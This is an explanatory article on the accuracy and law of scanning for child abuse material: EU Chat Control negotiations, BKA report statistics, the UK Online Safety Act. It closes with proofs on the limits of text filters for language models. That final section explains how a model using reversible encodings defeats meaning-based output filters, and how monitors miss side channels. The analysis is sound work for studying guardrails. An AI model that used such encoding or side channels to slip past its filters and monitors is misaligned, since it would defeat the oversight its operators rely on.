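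Wrong entries on the hash list are a more likely source of errors. If someone adds a harmless picture to the list, every copy of that picture will match, even though the hash is working as intended. Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn all told the Commission that their analysts review the hashes or the images behind them, which suggests that the lists contain mistakes. Reviewers may also disagree about whether a picture is illegal, especially if the person in it could be 17 or 19. PhotoDNA's laboratory figure doesn't cover either problem, or the matches that researchers deliberately constructed for Apple's NeuralHash.

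### Known images, new images and grooming

An analyst has already decided what a known image shows, so the scanner only has to recognise it. Because the right answers are known, a tester can mix known images with ordinary ones and count the scanner's mistakes. In Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, the researcher Vera Wilde argued in September 2026 that new material is a different problem because testers have no such answers to check against. The Commission's proposed permanent law covers known images, new images and grooming. Wilde criticises it for setting the same standard for all three in a single sentence, which requires the technology to be "sufficiently reliable".

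Wilde obtained figures from ZAC NRW, the central cybercrime unit of prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. The unit tested research classifiers on material that investigators had already seized and found false positive rates of 5 to 7%. The classifiers wrongly flagged flowers and babies in nappies. Their designers had set them to miss as little as possible, which is sensible for searching a suspect's computer, so these rates don't indicate the error rates of classifiers that a messaging company would deploy.

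These figures show how much the number of false positives depends on where a classifier is used. If a seized disk held 100,000 pictures, 10,000 of them forbidden, a classifier with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 6% would flag the 10,000 and another 5,400. An investigator could review all the flagged pictures in a few days. On Microsoft's stream, the same classifier would flag more than 570 million permitted items.

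Grooming is harder to define than either kind of image, because a single message is rarely forbidden on its own. The Commission describes software that rates a conversation on several characteristics and combines the ratings into a probability. The company sets the probability above which a person reviews the conversation. The Commission cites a review of research in which such methods reached an accuracy of 92%, but on a service where grooming is rare, most of the flagged conversations could still be innocent.

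Grooming is a growing part of what companies report. NCMEC received 106,069 reports of grooming concerning the EU in 2024, up from 7,691 in 2022, while the number of images, videos and other files in its reports halved to 2.65 million. Some of the grooming reports will have come from users' complaints rather than software. The only published error figure for grooming detection in the EU comes from Yubo.

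Wilde's central claim is that nobody can establish the accuracy of a detector for new material in advance, even in principle. This seems right for recall but not for false positives. Measuring a false positive rate requires permitted items, which make up almost all ordinary traffic. Reviewers could get a good estimate by taking ten million random messages and checking those the classifier flagged, although they would have to read private messages. Recall is much harder to measure because, at Microsoft's rate, those ten million messages would contain about 27 forbidden items, and someone would have to look through all ten million to find them. Testers could instead train a classifier on images known before a certain date and test it on images that the police found later. That would be informative, but it would cover only material that somebody eventually found.

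Wilde also relies on a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1953, after work with Alan Turing. If a naturalist has caught N butterflies, and n species have turned up exactly once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to an unseen species is about n/N. The naturalist learns roughly how common the unseen species are as a group, but not what any of them looks like. The theorem doesn't support Wilde's conclusion that research cannot make new abuse material identifiable, because it treats the species as having nothing in common. A classifier recognises a new picture by its resemblance to old ones, and people can partly test how well that works. Wilde argues more convincingly that the theorem assumes a stable population, whereas offenders change their behaviour in response to what gets caught.

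### From a flag to a police file

Companies send their reports to NCMEC, which forwards them to the police in the country concerned. The BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, received 205,728 reports this way in 2024. Of these, 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law, according to *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), a joint press release by the interior ministry (BMI), the BKA and the government's commissioner on child abuse (UBSKM). The other 99,375, or 48%, were not. In 2023, 89,336 reports were relevant, just under half of the total, according to a Bundestag paper (2025).

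Critics of scanning now often cite the figure. Meister reports that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day in June 2026. (Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would keep scanning on other legal grounds after the exception lapsed.) Only slightly more than half of the reports were relevant, Meister writes, under a heading that calls the rest "Falschmeldungen", or false reports. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, uses the same word.

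But 48% is not the error rate of a classifier or any other detector. According to the BKA's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte zum Nachteil von Kindern und Jugendlichen*, its staff first check whether each report is relevant under criminal law. The reports come mostly from American companies that apply American law and their own rules, so a scanner can match a picture correctly, and a reviewer can confirm the match, but the picture may still not be a crime in Germany. Sweden told the European Commission that not all the reports it receives reflect crimes under Swedish law either. Some reports begin with a user's complaint and involve no detector. The BKA's split therefore doesn't show how many of the 99,375 reports resulted from a detector's mistake.

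The figure is a fair measure of the burden on the police. BKA staff had to read about 270 reports a day that turned out not to involve a crime under German law, and each one disclosed somebody's private content to the authorities.

A report can correctly identify abuse material but implicate the wrong person. In 2024 the prosecutors of ZAC NRW declined to open around 2,300 investigations because someone had hijacked the suspects' social media accounts and posted abuse material from them. A reviewer who looked at the pictures would have confirmed every flag, so Google's method would count these cases as successes. Meta's method would count a case as an error if the owner appealed and got the account back. The unit's head, Markus Hartmann, gave the number to Wilde, who adds that a prosecutor had to read each case before dropping it. The unit has thirteen prosecutors for this work, and they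 completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025.

The reports are difficult to track any further. The BKA's president said it forwarded cases to state authorities 16,000 times in 2024, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. That is far fewer than the 106,353 relevant reports, but the others weren't necessarily worthless. Several reports can concern the same user, as Sweden also told the Commission, and some users can't be traced. Denmark received 10,918 reports that year and opened 2,097 cases. In September 2026, Rupp, Jünger and colleagues submitted a parliamentary question, *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*, asking the German government how many of the 106,353 relevant reports had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions. The answer would be more useful than the 48% figure because it would show how often a flag was confirmed after someone examined the evidence.

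### How much human review can absorb

Child-protection groups reply that no detector is perfect and that nobody expects one to be. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection responded to an open letter by scientists in *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies* (2023). That letter was the first of several, and the latest had 594 signatures by 1 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). The Centre compares scanners with speed cameras, airport security and drug-sniffing dogs, which also make mistakes that people handle with further checks. It objects that the scientists ask for an "acceptable" number of errors but never specify one. It also says that critics made the same argument against PhotoDNA years ago and that "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized".

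This reply is strong for known images. The Centre has used perceptual hashing for more than ten years and says it detects and removes tens of thousands of images a day. Google's figures also support the reply, since its reviewers rejected only 10 matches in a year. The Centre is also right that anyone who objects to errors should say what error rate they would accept. One could reasonably require, for example, that at least half of all flags be correct, and hash matching easily meets that standard.

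PhotoDNA's record is much weaker evidence about classifiers, because PhotoDNA has a far lower false positive rate than they do. The hypothetical classifier on Microsoft's stream would send reviewers 9.6 million innocent items a year. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take 80,000 hours, or about fifty people working full time, which Microsoft could afford. Conversations would take longer to review than pictures, but cost alone would not rule out human review.

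The reviewers' mistakes would be a bigger problem. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the false flags, 96,000 innocent items would go to the authorities alongside 26,000 correctly flagged ones, and about four in five reports would be wrong. Reviewers would have to clear 99.7% of the innocent items for half of the reports to be correct. The Commission has no figures on how often reviewers make mistakes.

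Review also doesn't protect the privacy of the people whose content is checked. The pictures that a classifier mistakes for abuse material are likely to include family photos of small children and nude pictures that adults or teenagers sent to each other, and reviewers would see millions of them. A speed camera triggered by mistake exposes nothing comparable. Review would not have helped the owners of the hijacked accounts in North Rhine-Westphalia either, because the detector had correctly identified the pictures as abuse material.

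### What companies have to publish

The companies already have to publish error figures. The 2021 law required a first report by 3 February 2022 and another by 31 January each year after, and the reports had to include the number and ratio of errors. If the renewed exception keeps this timetable, the next reports are due at the end of January 2027. The Commission drew up a standard form in November 2024 to make the figures comparable. No company used it for that year's report, and they said it had arrived too late in the reporting period. The Commission also found that the companies had given one figure for all their technologies combined instead of an error rate for each.

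The Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to say definitively whether the exception is proportionate, but that there were "no indications" that it isn't. No company had measured its missed cases or its false positive rate, so the Commission probably lacked the data that could have provided such an indication. It had better evidence of the benefits, although the figures from member states are incomplete. It reports that the police identified thousands of children in the period and that companies removed millions of images and videos.

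*One Law, Two Problems* (Wilde, 2026) proposes splitting the permanent law in two. Authorities could order a company to search for known material under roughly the rules already proposed, as long as someone measured the scanner's performance on unfiltered traffic and published the results periodically. They could not order a search for new material until someone had registered a plan for testing the detector. The plan would have to state who would determine the correct answers, how, on what schedule and against what baseline, but it would not have to include results.

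This is more moderate than Wilde's claim that such testing is impossible, and more useful. A company that measured its scanner on unfiltered traffic would have to disclose how many items it examined, the number missing from Google's and Meta's reports. A testing plan for new material would at least force a decision about how to estimate recall, but good estimates would require reviewers to read a random sample of messages that no detector had flagged.

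## How EU lawmakers came to leave encrypted messages out of scanning

The permanent law that Wilde wants to split in two is the Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, which critics call "Chat Control". The European Commission proposed it in May 2022, and the EU still hasn't adopted it. News coverage often confuses it with a separate, temporary law, which Google, Meta and others rely on for their voluntary scanning. The temporary law now excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. Negotiators have provisionally agreed that the permanent law will not force anyone to open them, but that agreement is less firm than it looks.

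### Three answers to who should scan

The Commission drafts EU laws, but this one needs approval from both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. The three started from different positions.

Under the Commission's draft, authorities could issue detection orders requiring particular services to search their users' content for abuse images and grooming. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, notes that the draft extended to end-to-end encrypted content, through client-side scanning. To comply with such an order, a messaging company that could not read its users' messages would have had to scan them on users' devices or give up the encryption.

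Parliament settled its position in November 2023. It kept compulsory scanning orders, but only as a last resort. A court had to issue them for a limited time, and they had to target users under suspicion. Parliament also rejected scanning encrypted messages.

The governments needed two more years, partly because of their own lawyers. According to Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, the Council's legal service considers it unlawful to scan private communications without suspicion. On 26 November 2025 the governments agreed on a text with no compulsory detection. eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* explains that this text kept the rest of the Commission's structure, including duties to assess and reduce risks, orders to remove material, and a new EU agency.

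| | Must companies scan? | Whose content? | End-to-end encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, May 2022 | Yes, if an authority orders it | All users of the service | Included |
| Parliament, November 2023 | Yes, if a court orders it | Users under suspicion | Excluded |
| Council, November 2025 | No, but they may | All users of the service | No duty to scan |

Parliament worries most about surveillance, yet it wants to be able to compel companies to scan. The governments want scanning to be voluntary but would allow it to cover everyone. Paulic reports in *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament over child sexual abuse* that Magnus Brunner, the EU's home affairs commissioner, was disappointed by the governments' text and preferred Parliament's.

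However, when the European Parliament and the Council, which both had to pass the law, began negotiating on 9 December 2025, neither still wanted to compel scanning of encrypted messages. The Global Encryption Coalition's Steering Committee welcomed this but warned that the Commission might keep pressing for client-side scanning.

The two bodies seem to have had different reasons. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest of leaked and official documents, reports that Parliament would not discuss detection at all unless encrypted messages were protected. It also describes a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November 2026, in which France's representative presents giving up the scanning of encrypted content as a concession to Parliament. At least some governments therefore gave way as part of a bargain, not because they had accepted the security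 case against scanning on devices, which had persuaded Apple. They may withdraw the concession if Parliament offers too little in return.

### How the temporary law lapsed and came back

Lawmakers extended the temporary law of 2021 once, to 3 April 2026, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it by another two years.

On 11 March 2026 Parliament voted 458 to 103 for an extension that significantly limited what companies could scan (vote figures from Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves Commission’s proposal to extend ePrivacy Directive derogation*). EU governments wanted to keep the old rules without the new limits, and two rounds of talks within a week failed. On 26 March Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, and the law lapsed eight days later.

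In June the President of the Parliament, Roberta Metsola, told the heads of government that it was time to move forward with the proposal. The Council of the EU's *Rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2026), a note to the governments' ambassadors dated 22 June, explains that the Council could do this by adopting the extension as its formal position and sending it back to Parliament for a second reading. According to the note, nobody had done this before with a proposal that Parliament had already rejected.

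At second reading, the Council's text becomes law unless at least 361 members of Parliament, a majority of all members including those absent, vote to reject or change it. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the text, which was three more than had defeated the extension in March but 47 too few to reject it under this rule.

Changing the text also takes 361 votes, and Parliament did reach that number for an amendment that excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. Evidently, more members were willing to protect encryption than to stop scanning altogether. Stan (2026), in *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill*, reported that the exemption satisfied neither side. The governments accepted the amendment two weeks later, and the resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 is valid until 3 April 2028.

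The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) excludes communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Encryption will be applied to a photo that someone is about to send on WhatsApp, and has been applied to one that has just arrived. The wording therefore appears to rule out client-side scanning on both the sender's and the recipient's phone, as well as any attempt to read the message in transit.

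For messages without this encryption, companies may look for known images, new images and grooming, but may not scan audio. A person has to confirm new material or grooming before the company reports it. Under a condition carried over from the 2021 law, software that scans text may only detect suspicious patterns and must not be able to "deduce the substance of the content". It is hard to see how a modern language model could meet this condition, since it classifies a conversation by interpreting its meaning.

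### What the permanent law would leave out

Accounts differ on whether the permanent law covers encrypted communications. Meister, citing a negotiating text of 26 May 2026, writes that the institutions have provisionally excluded encrypted content from the law's scope, and that client-side scanning is therefore probably no longer under consideration. But the Council's note of 22 June describes encrypted communications as "included in the scope". It adds that the law would not weaken or circumvent security measures, or require providers to decrypt data or create access to end-to-end encrypted data.

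The two accounts are probably compatible. Encrypted services would have to follow the law's other rules, but nobody could order them to open messages. For instance, a messaging company that found a risk of abuse on its service would still have to reduce it, though the note leaves the choice of measures to the company "in principle". Some measures, such as age checks, don't require reading messages. The governments want these checks to be compulsory on messaging services where adults might approach children, while Parliament wants them to be optional.

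However, a rule against forcing companies to scan encrypted messages does not forbid them to do so voluntarily. The temporary law closes this gap by explicitly excluding encrypted messages. At the end of November, the Irish government, which chairs the Council until the end of 2026, proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the permanent law's rules on voluntary scanning. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported the proposal from a document that leaked on 1 December. The German Bar Association warns that the change could allow voluntary client-side scanning.

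Companies would still have to want to scan messages on the device, and Apple's experience is a discouraging example. But a company with a legal duty to reduce risk might find on-device scanning the easiest way to satisfy its regulator, so the proposal would matter even if no company now plans to use it.

### The dispute in December 2026

Tar (2026) reported in *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law* that by late June the negotiators had agreed on almost everything except detection. Two questions about unencrypted private messages have held up the law since then.

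One disagreement is over what companies may look for. According to the German cable, at least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. Several others would accept known and new images, and some would accept only known ones. France and Hungary treat grooming as a red line. Parliament wants companies to search only for known material.

The other question is whose messages companies may search. Parliament insists that each search should target specific users and have a judge's approval. The Council's negotiators have no mandate to accept this for private messages, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a campaigner's summary of the Council's note on the talks of 29 September. Some governments oppose orders against specific users, and others oppose any order that leads to indiscriminate scanning. In June, Meister listed Italy, Poland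 and Austria among the governments critical of any scanning by providers.

The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new mandate. Reuter, writing that afternoon, reported no decision and said it was far from certain that the negotiators would finish at their next meeting, on 8 December. The Irish government had considered approaching the leaders of Parliament's political groups because it thought the negotiators were too rigid, but it denies having contacted any of the leaders. If the talks fail, the temporary law stays in force until April 2028, so neither side has to give in this month.

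One option being discussed would combine voluntary scanning of everyone with compulsory orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil liberties group, told Reuter that this was ridiculous as a compromise, because Parliament's whole objection is to scanning everyone. Each side would get the instrument it asked for, but Parliament wanted the orders to replace general scanning.

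### Searching suspects or searching everyone

The choice between targeted and general scanning has a large effect on the error rates. Take the hypothetical classifier with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. On everything that passes through Microsoft's services, where one item in 370,000 was identified as abuse material, about 0.27% of its flags would be correct. Suppose instead that a court limits the search to accounts under suspicion, and that one item in 100 there is forbidden. Then

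precision = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 91%

The better result comes entirely from the higher base rate, because the software is the same. Reviewers would also see far fewer innocent people's pictures.

Limiting searches to suspects lowers recall. If the accounts under suspicion hold 5% of all the forbidden material on a service, a targeted search can find at most 5% of it, however good the detector is. It can't discover an offender whom nobody suspects. Meister reports that the governments also have "clear doubts" about the usefulness of targeted orders, because the police can already obtain a suspect's data from the provider and examine it themselves. This seems right for most investigations. An order might still be useful for watching an account over time, but it would be a modest addition to what the police can do now.

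General scanning is mainly a way of finding suspects, whereas targeted scanning gathers evidence about people who are already suspects. Parliament's plan therefore serves a different purpose from the Council's. People who want to find unknown offenders will consider it nearly useless, but its limit to existing suspects will be its main merit for those who think the state needs a reason before searching someone.

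Parliament's two restrictions also work poorly together. Targeting most improves the accuracy of classifiers, which look for new images and grooming, but Parliament would allow searches only for known images, which hash matching finds precisely without targeting. For accuracy alone, it would make more sense to allow hash matching widely and classifiers only against suspects. Parliament limits both on principle, however, so lower error rates would not resolve its objection.

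According to Alexandersson, some governments might accept a compromise that requires companies to draw up search plans, with a review afterwards, and to aim searches at parts of a service and, where possible, at individual users. Searching only the parts of a service where abuse is common would raise the base rate without requiring a named suspect. But companies would still search many people who have done nothing wrong, and the Council insists that no such rule may delay voluntary scanning.

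### The case for scanning and the case against it

Child-protection groups argue that the police depend on what companies find. Many victims come forward only years later, and cde.ual.es' *La Comisión celebra el acuerdo político sobre las normas de derecho penal* notes that new EU rules give them more time to report for this reason. Until then, a picture in somebody's messages may be the only sign of the abuse that anyone else sees. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported that when the temporary law was about to lapse, the head of Europol, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations.

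The groups also want legal certainty. In the German cable, the Commission's representative said some companies don't search at scale across the EU because they are unsure whether it is legal. In December 2025, a coalition of child-rights organisations called for a permanent legal basis covering every form of abuse, including grooming. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and has them removed, told the Irish government this week that children's safety was at risk unless lawmakers agreed "without delay" (O’Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*).

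Scanning is meant to help victims as well as catch offenders. The temporary law's preamble mentions people whose pictures have circulated for years and who are harmed again each time someone shares them. Removing a known picture helps them even if the police never identify the sender, and arrest statistics don't measure this benefit.

In their open letters, the scientists oppose all of this, arguing that detection on this scale makes too many mistakes and that the people it is meant to catch can easily avoid it. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, describes the 594 signatories of the latest letter as researchers in cybersecurity and privacy who want the EU to abandon "indiscriminate" scanning (*EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, 2026). If the scientists are right, the EU would search the messages of innocent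 people and careless offenders while the most dangerous offenders used something else.

Lawyers and civil liberties groups also object to scanning, however well it works. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, told Reuter that mass surveillance does not become compatible with the rule of law just because it is voluntary for the provider. The provider decides whether to scan, and users can avoid it only by using another service.

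### Which of these claims evidence can settle

The two sides disagree less about accuracy than they make it sound. The Internet Watch Foundation is referring to the matching of known images when it calls the technology effective and already in use, and the companies' figures support that claim. The scientists' objection is strongest for classifiers that run on ordinary traffic. Testing could settle most of the remaining disagreement, except over what share of new material the classifiers catch.

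Effectiveness is harder to establish. The largest companies kept scanning after the temporary law lapsed, even though they had no exemption to rely on for more than three months, so the lapse did not provide a natural experiment. Germany's federal police were still receiving more than 500 reports a day in June, compared with about 560 a day in 2024. Those numbers don't show the sharp slowdown that Europol feared, but they also don't show that the police could do without scanning, because most of it never stopped.

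A better test would follow reports through to their outcome, as requested in the German parliamentary question, and record how often the police already knew of the suspect. Spain's representative said in the cable that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. If those videos were public, they are weak evidence about private messages. The Council's lawyers see no problem with voluntary scanning of public content.

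The compromise on encryption has strengthened the scientists' point about evasion. The law keeps scanners out of WhatsApp and Signal, so offenders can avoid scanning without any technical skill by using those apps. A company can also put its users' messages beyond scanning by encrypting them, as Meta did with Messenger. Yet Meta found 1.5 million items in the EU in 2024, so many people share this material where companies can see it. Both sides can be right, since scanning may catch many careless offenders and almost none of the careful ones. The number of children abused by the careful offenders is unknown, but it matters more than the number of files.

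Measurements alone cannot settle whether scanning violates users' rights, because even a scanner that never made a mistake would search everyone's messages. Lawmakers acknowledged in the temporary law that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, and under EU law such an interference must be necessary and proportionate. Accuracy and effectiveness matter to that judgement, because a search that finds little or flags many innocent people is harder to justify. But someone still has to weigh them against the confidentiality of several hundred million people's messages.

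Children's rights are on both sides of this balance. Scanning can protect a child's dignity and physical safety, but according to the law's preamble, victims also need confidential messages to talk to a trusted adult or a lawyer. Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator in Parliament, told Rudl that any text allowing mass surveillance would be unlawful and would fail in court. The Council's lawyers share at least part of this view. Meister reports that they objected to the May 2026 compromise too, because it still involved a general search of private communications. Their opinion isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the legal question.

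### The power in British law

The United Kingdom kept the power to order scanning, which the EU's lawmakers have given up. Under the Online Safety Act of 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can order a service to use accredited technology to find child abuse material in private messages as well as public posts. It can also order a company to make its best efforts to develop such technology. Ofcom can issue these orders only if it considers them necessary and proportionate. The Act makes no exception for end-to-end encryption, but a minister told the House of Lords in September 2023 that Ofcom would require scanning only where it was technically feasible.

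Accreditation means that a tool has met minimum standards of accuracy, which the government approves on Ofcom's advice. From December 2024 to March 2025, Ofcom consulted on how to set these standards. It cannot order anyone to use a tool until the standards exist and the tool has met them.

In this respect the British law is more demanding than the EU's temporary one, which only requires technology to be "sufficiently reliable" and to keep errors as low as possible. A fixed standard would answer the child-protection groups' complaint that critics never name an acceptable number of errors. But it would have to specify the traffic being scanned as well as the software, because the same tool can be right nine times out of ten when scanning suspects' accounts but almost never when scanning everyone's. A tool that met the standard would still have to run on the user's device to read an encrypted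 message, and accuracy is only one of the objections to that.

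## What has been proved about filters that judge text alone

Ofcom will have to base its accuracy standards on tests, and testing today's detectors can't rule out a better one in the future. Mathematicians have, however, proved a few limits that no filter can overcome if it judges an output only from its text, or from its text and the prompt. These proofs are about what is possible in principle, and people easily read too much into them.

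### One ciphertext and two messages

Suppose a filter receives the output QXLT, which someone made by adding a secret key to a four-letter word. The sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds the key to the word letter by letter, and subtracts 26 from any sum above 25. A reader decrypts the output by subtracting the key and adding 26 to any negative result, so two readers with different keys will get different words.

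| | 1st letter | 2nd letter | 3rd letter | 4th letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext QXLT | 16 | 23 | 11 | 19 |
| Key OXBP | 14 | 23 | 1 | 15 |
| Result: CAKE | 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Key PJZS | 15 | 9 | 25 | 18 |
| Result: BOMB | 1 | 14 | 12 | 1 |

There are 26^4 (456,976) possible keys, and for every four-letter string, exactly one key decrypts QXLT to that string. If the sender picked the key at random, BOMB and CAKE were equally likely to encrypt to QXLT.

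The American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), called this perfect secrecy. It means that someone who intercepts the ciphertext has no reason to change their estimate of how likely each message is. Write M for a message and E for the ciphertext. By Bayes' theorem,

P(M given E) = P(M) × P(E given M) / P(E)

With a random key, every four-letter message has the same chance of becoming QXLT, 1 in 456,976. The overall chance of seeing QXLT, P(E), is then also 1 in 456,976, so the two cancel in Bayes' rule. If one message in a thousand is BOMB, the chance that QXLT stands for BOMB is still one in a thousand.

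A filter can block or pass QXLT, but its decision is independent of the message. Its recall therefore equals its false positive rate, and its precision equals the base rate, as if it flagged messages at random. More training or computing power would not change this.

Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so a long message needs an equally long key. With a shorter key, the ciphertext reveals more about the message as it gets longer. In a cipher that shifts every letter by the same amount, which has only 26 keys, Shannon found that three letters of ciphertext left four likely readings and five letters left one. Everyday encryption also uses short keys, but it is secure because finding the key would take an infeasible amount of computation. In practice, a filter can learn little more from such a ciphertext than from a perfectly secret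 one.

The filter could still block QXLT because it isn't a word, but it would then also block other unreadable but innocent outputs. It could easily enforce a rule against the string QXLT itself. But it can't determine from the text whether QXLT breaks a rule against telling people about bombs, because that depends on what the recipient can recover. QXLT breaks that rule only if the recipient has the key PJZS.

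*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proved that a filter that judges outputs by their meaning must permit all of them or none if the model can apply any reversible encoding and the recipient may be able to reverse one that the filter cannot. This holds even when outputs have a maximum length. The strict result does not cover filters that also use the user's prompts.

### Policies that a program can decide

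*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, by Ahmed Amer, Loren Kinczel and Darrell Long, leaves out the recipient and treats a policy as a fixed set of forbidden strings, so QXLT is either forbidden or permitted regardless of who reads it. Even without ambiguity about which strings are forbidden, some policies have no perfect filter.

Their model has three parts. The generator, which represents the language model, is a program that takes a prompt and a seed (the random choices a model makes as it writes) and returns a string of text. The policy is the set of forbidden strings. The output filter takes a prompt and an output, always finishes, and returns "block" or "pass". An exact filter blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, so it can't simply block everything or pass everything to avoid one kind of mistake.

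An exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable. This means that some program can take any string and correctly determine whether the policy forbids it in a finite, though possibly enormous, amount of time. A list of banned phrases is decidable because a program can search the output for each phrase.

Policies about what computer code does are harder, because of the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program, D, existed, someone could write another program, C, that takes the text of any program and uses D to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. C then runs forever if D's answer is "stops", and stops if D's answer is "runs forever". When C is given its own text, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong about C and therefore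 cannot exist.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example of what this means for safety. A program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026, is that no such number exists. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Since there is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, any test of realistic length would find nothing wrong.

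A proof of the conjecture would show that this program is safe, and mathematicians may well find one. But for every calculation, there is a similar program that runs the calculation and does something harmful if it ever stops. A method that could identify all the safe programs of this kind would solve the halting problem.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Amer and colleagues assume in Theorem 1 that the generator can produce any string, of any length, given the right prompt and seed. Under that assumption, a policy has an exact filter if and only if it is decidable. Any filter for an undecidable policy misjudges infinitely many strings.

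If a policy is decidable, a filter can enforce it by running the deciding program on each output and blocking what the program classes as forbidden.

For the other direction, suppose that someone has an exact filter. They can use it to decide the policy, as follows.

1. Take any string w. The filter needs a prompt as well as an output, so try out prompts and seeds in a fixed order until the generator produces w. This search always ends, because the generator can produce every string.
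2. Give the filter the prompt that worked, together with w. The filter is exact, so its verdict on w is correct.

These steps give the right answer for every string and always finish, so the policy is decidable. An undecidable policy therefore can't have an exact filter. The search in the first step might take longer than the age of the universe, but decidability only requires that it end.

Any filter for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could list the strings it got wrong and reverse the verdict on each. The corrected filter would be exact, which is impossible. An operator who fixes mistakes one at a time will therefore never fix them all. A filter that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones, and a filter that passes every permitted output also lets through infinitely many forbidden ones.

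The proof covers every program, including a language model that acts as a judge, so a more sophisticated filter does not help. Randomness does not help either, because for an undecidable policy, any filter that makes random choices is wrong at least half the time on at least one output.

Amer and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is old. Their results follow from theorems that Turing, Kurt Gödel and Henry Rice had proved by 1953, and Fred Cohen showed in 1987 that no program can recognise every computer virus. Antivirus software turned out to be useful anyway, which suggests that people who run filters need not worry much about the theorem.

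### Which policies are undecidable

| What the policy forbids | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| Outputs that contain a banned phrase | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic | No |
| Programs that would ever perform a harmful action | No |
| Programs that would perform one within a fixed number of steps | Yes |
| Messages that would lead an ideal follower of instructions to a harmful action | No |

Small changes can make a decidable policy undecidable, or the reverse. For example, a policy against false statements of arithmetic is undecidable if the statements can involve both addition and multiplication, but decidable if they involve only addition. The last row assumes an ideal follower of instructions, who carries out any program exactly with unlimited time and memory. No person can do that, and Amer and colleagues warn that the result is not a theorem about persuasion.

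Most of what AI companies want to block is not in this table. Nobody has defined "instructions for building a weapon" as an exact set of strings, so we can't yet ask whether that set is decidable. A company might choose a definition that a program can check, and the theorem would then allow an exact filter, but the definition would probably miss some of what the company wanted to block.

The office assistant's rule about bank details shows the difficulty, because it can be read in two ways. It might forbid any output that contains a customer's account number in digits. This is a rule about form, and a program with the list of numbers can enforce it exactly. Or it might forbid any output from which the supplier could work out the number, which makes it a rule about meaning, like the rule about bombs. Most people who write such a rule probably intend the second version, but the filter they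 buy enforces something closer to the first.

Pérez-Acle shows that it is harder to check whether a program keeps a secret than whether it avoids a certain action. Someone who watches a program for long enough will catch any forbidden action, although no amount of watching will prove that the program is safe. One version of the secrecy rule requires the program to publish the same thing whichever of two secrets it received. Two runs that have matched so far may differ later. If one run has published less than the other, it may have stopped, which would be a leak, or it may just be slow. In general, machine-checkable evidence cannot confirm every program that keeps the secret, nor can it confirm every program that leaks it.

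### Stopping an action instead of judging the text

A filter has to predict from a program's text what the program will do, which is often much harder than an action monitor's task of recognising what the program is about to do.

Amer and colleagues model a program's run as a sequence of actions and a policy as a set of forbidden sequences. Every continuation of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden. Before each action, the monitor receives the program's past actions and the action it is about to take, then either allows that action or stops the program. An exact monitor stops every run just before it becomes forbidden and never interferes with a permitted run. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden sequences is decidable (Theorem 2).

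If the policy is a list of harmful actions, whether an action is forbidden is always decidable, because the monitor only has to check the list. Suppose the Goldbach program deletes the company's files only if it finds a counterexample to the conjecture. To judge the program in advance, a filter would have to determine whether the conjecture is true. A monitor can let the search run indefinitely and stop the program if it tries to delete a file.

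The guarantee holds only if somebody has named the harmful actions in advance and the monitor can see and stop every action. In real systems, a monitor can fail to see or stop some actions in ways that are hard to notice. Amer and colleagues mention research on side channels, which are routes that carry information out of a system but were not intended as outputs.

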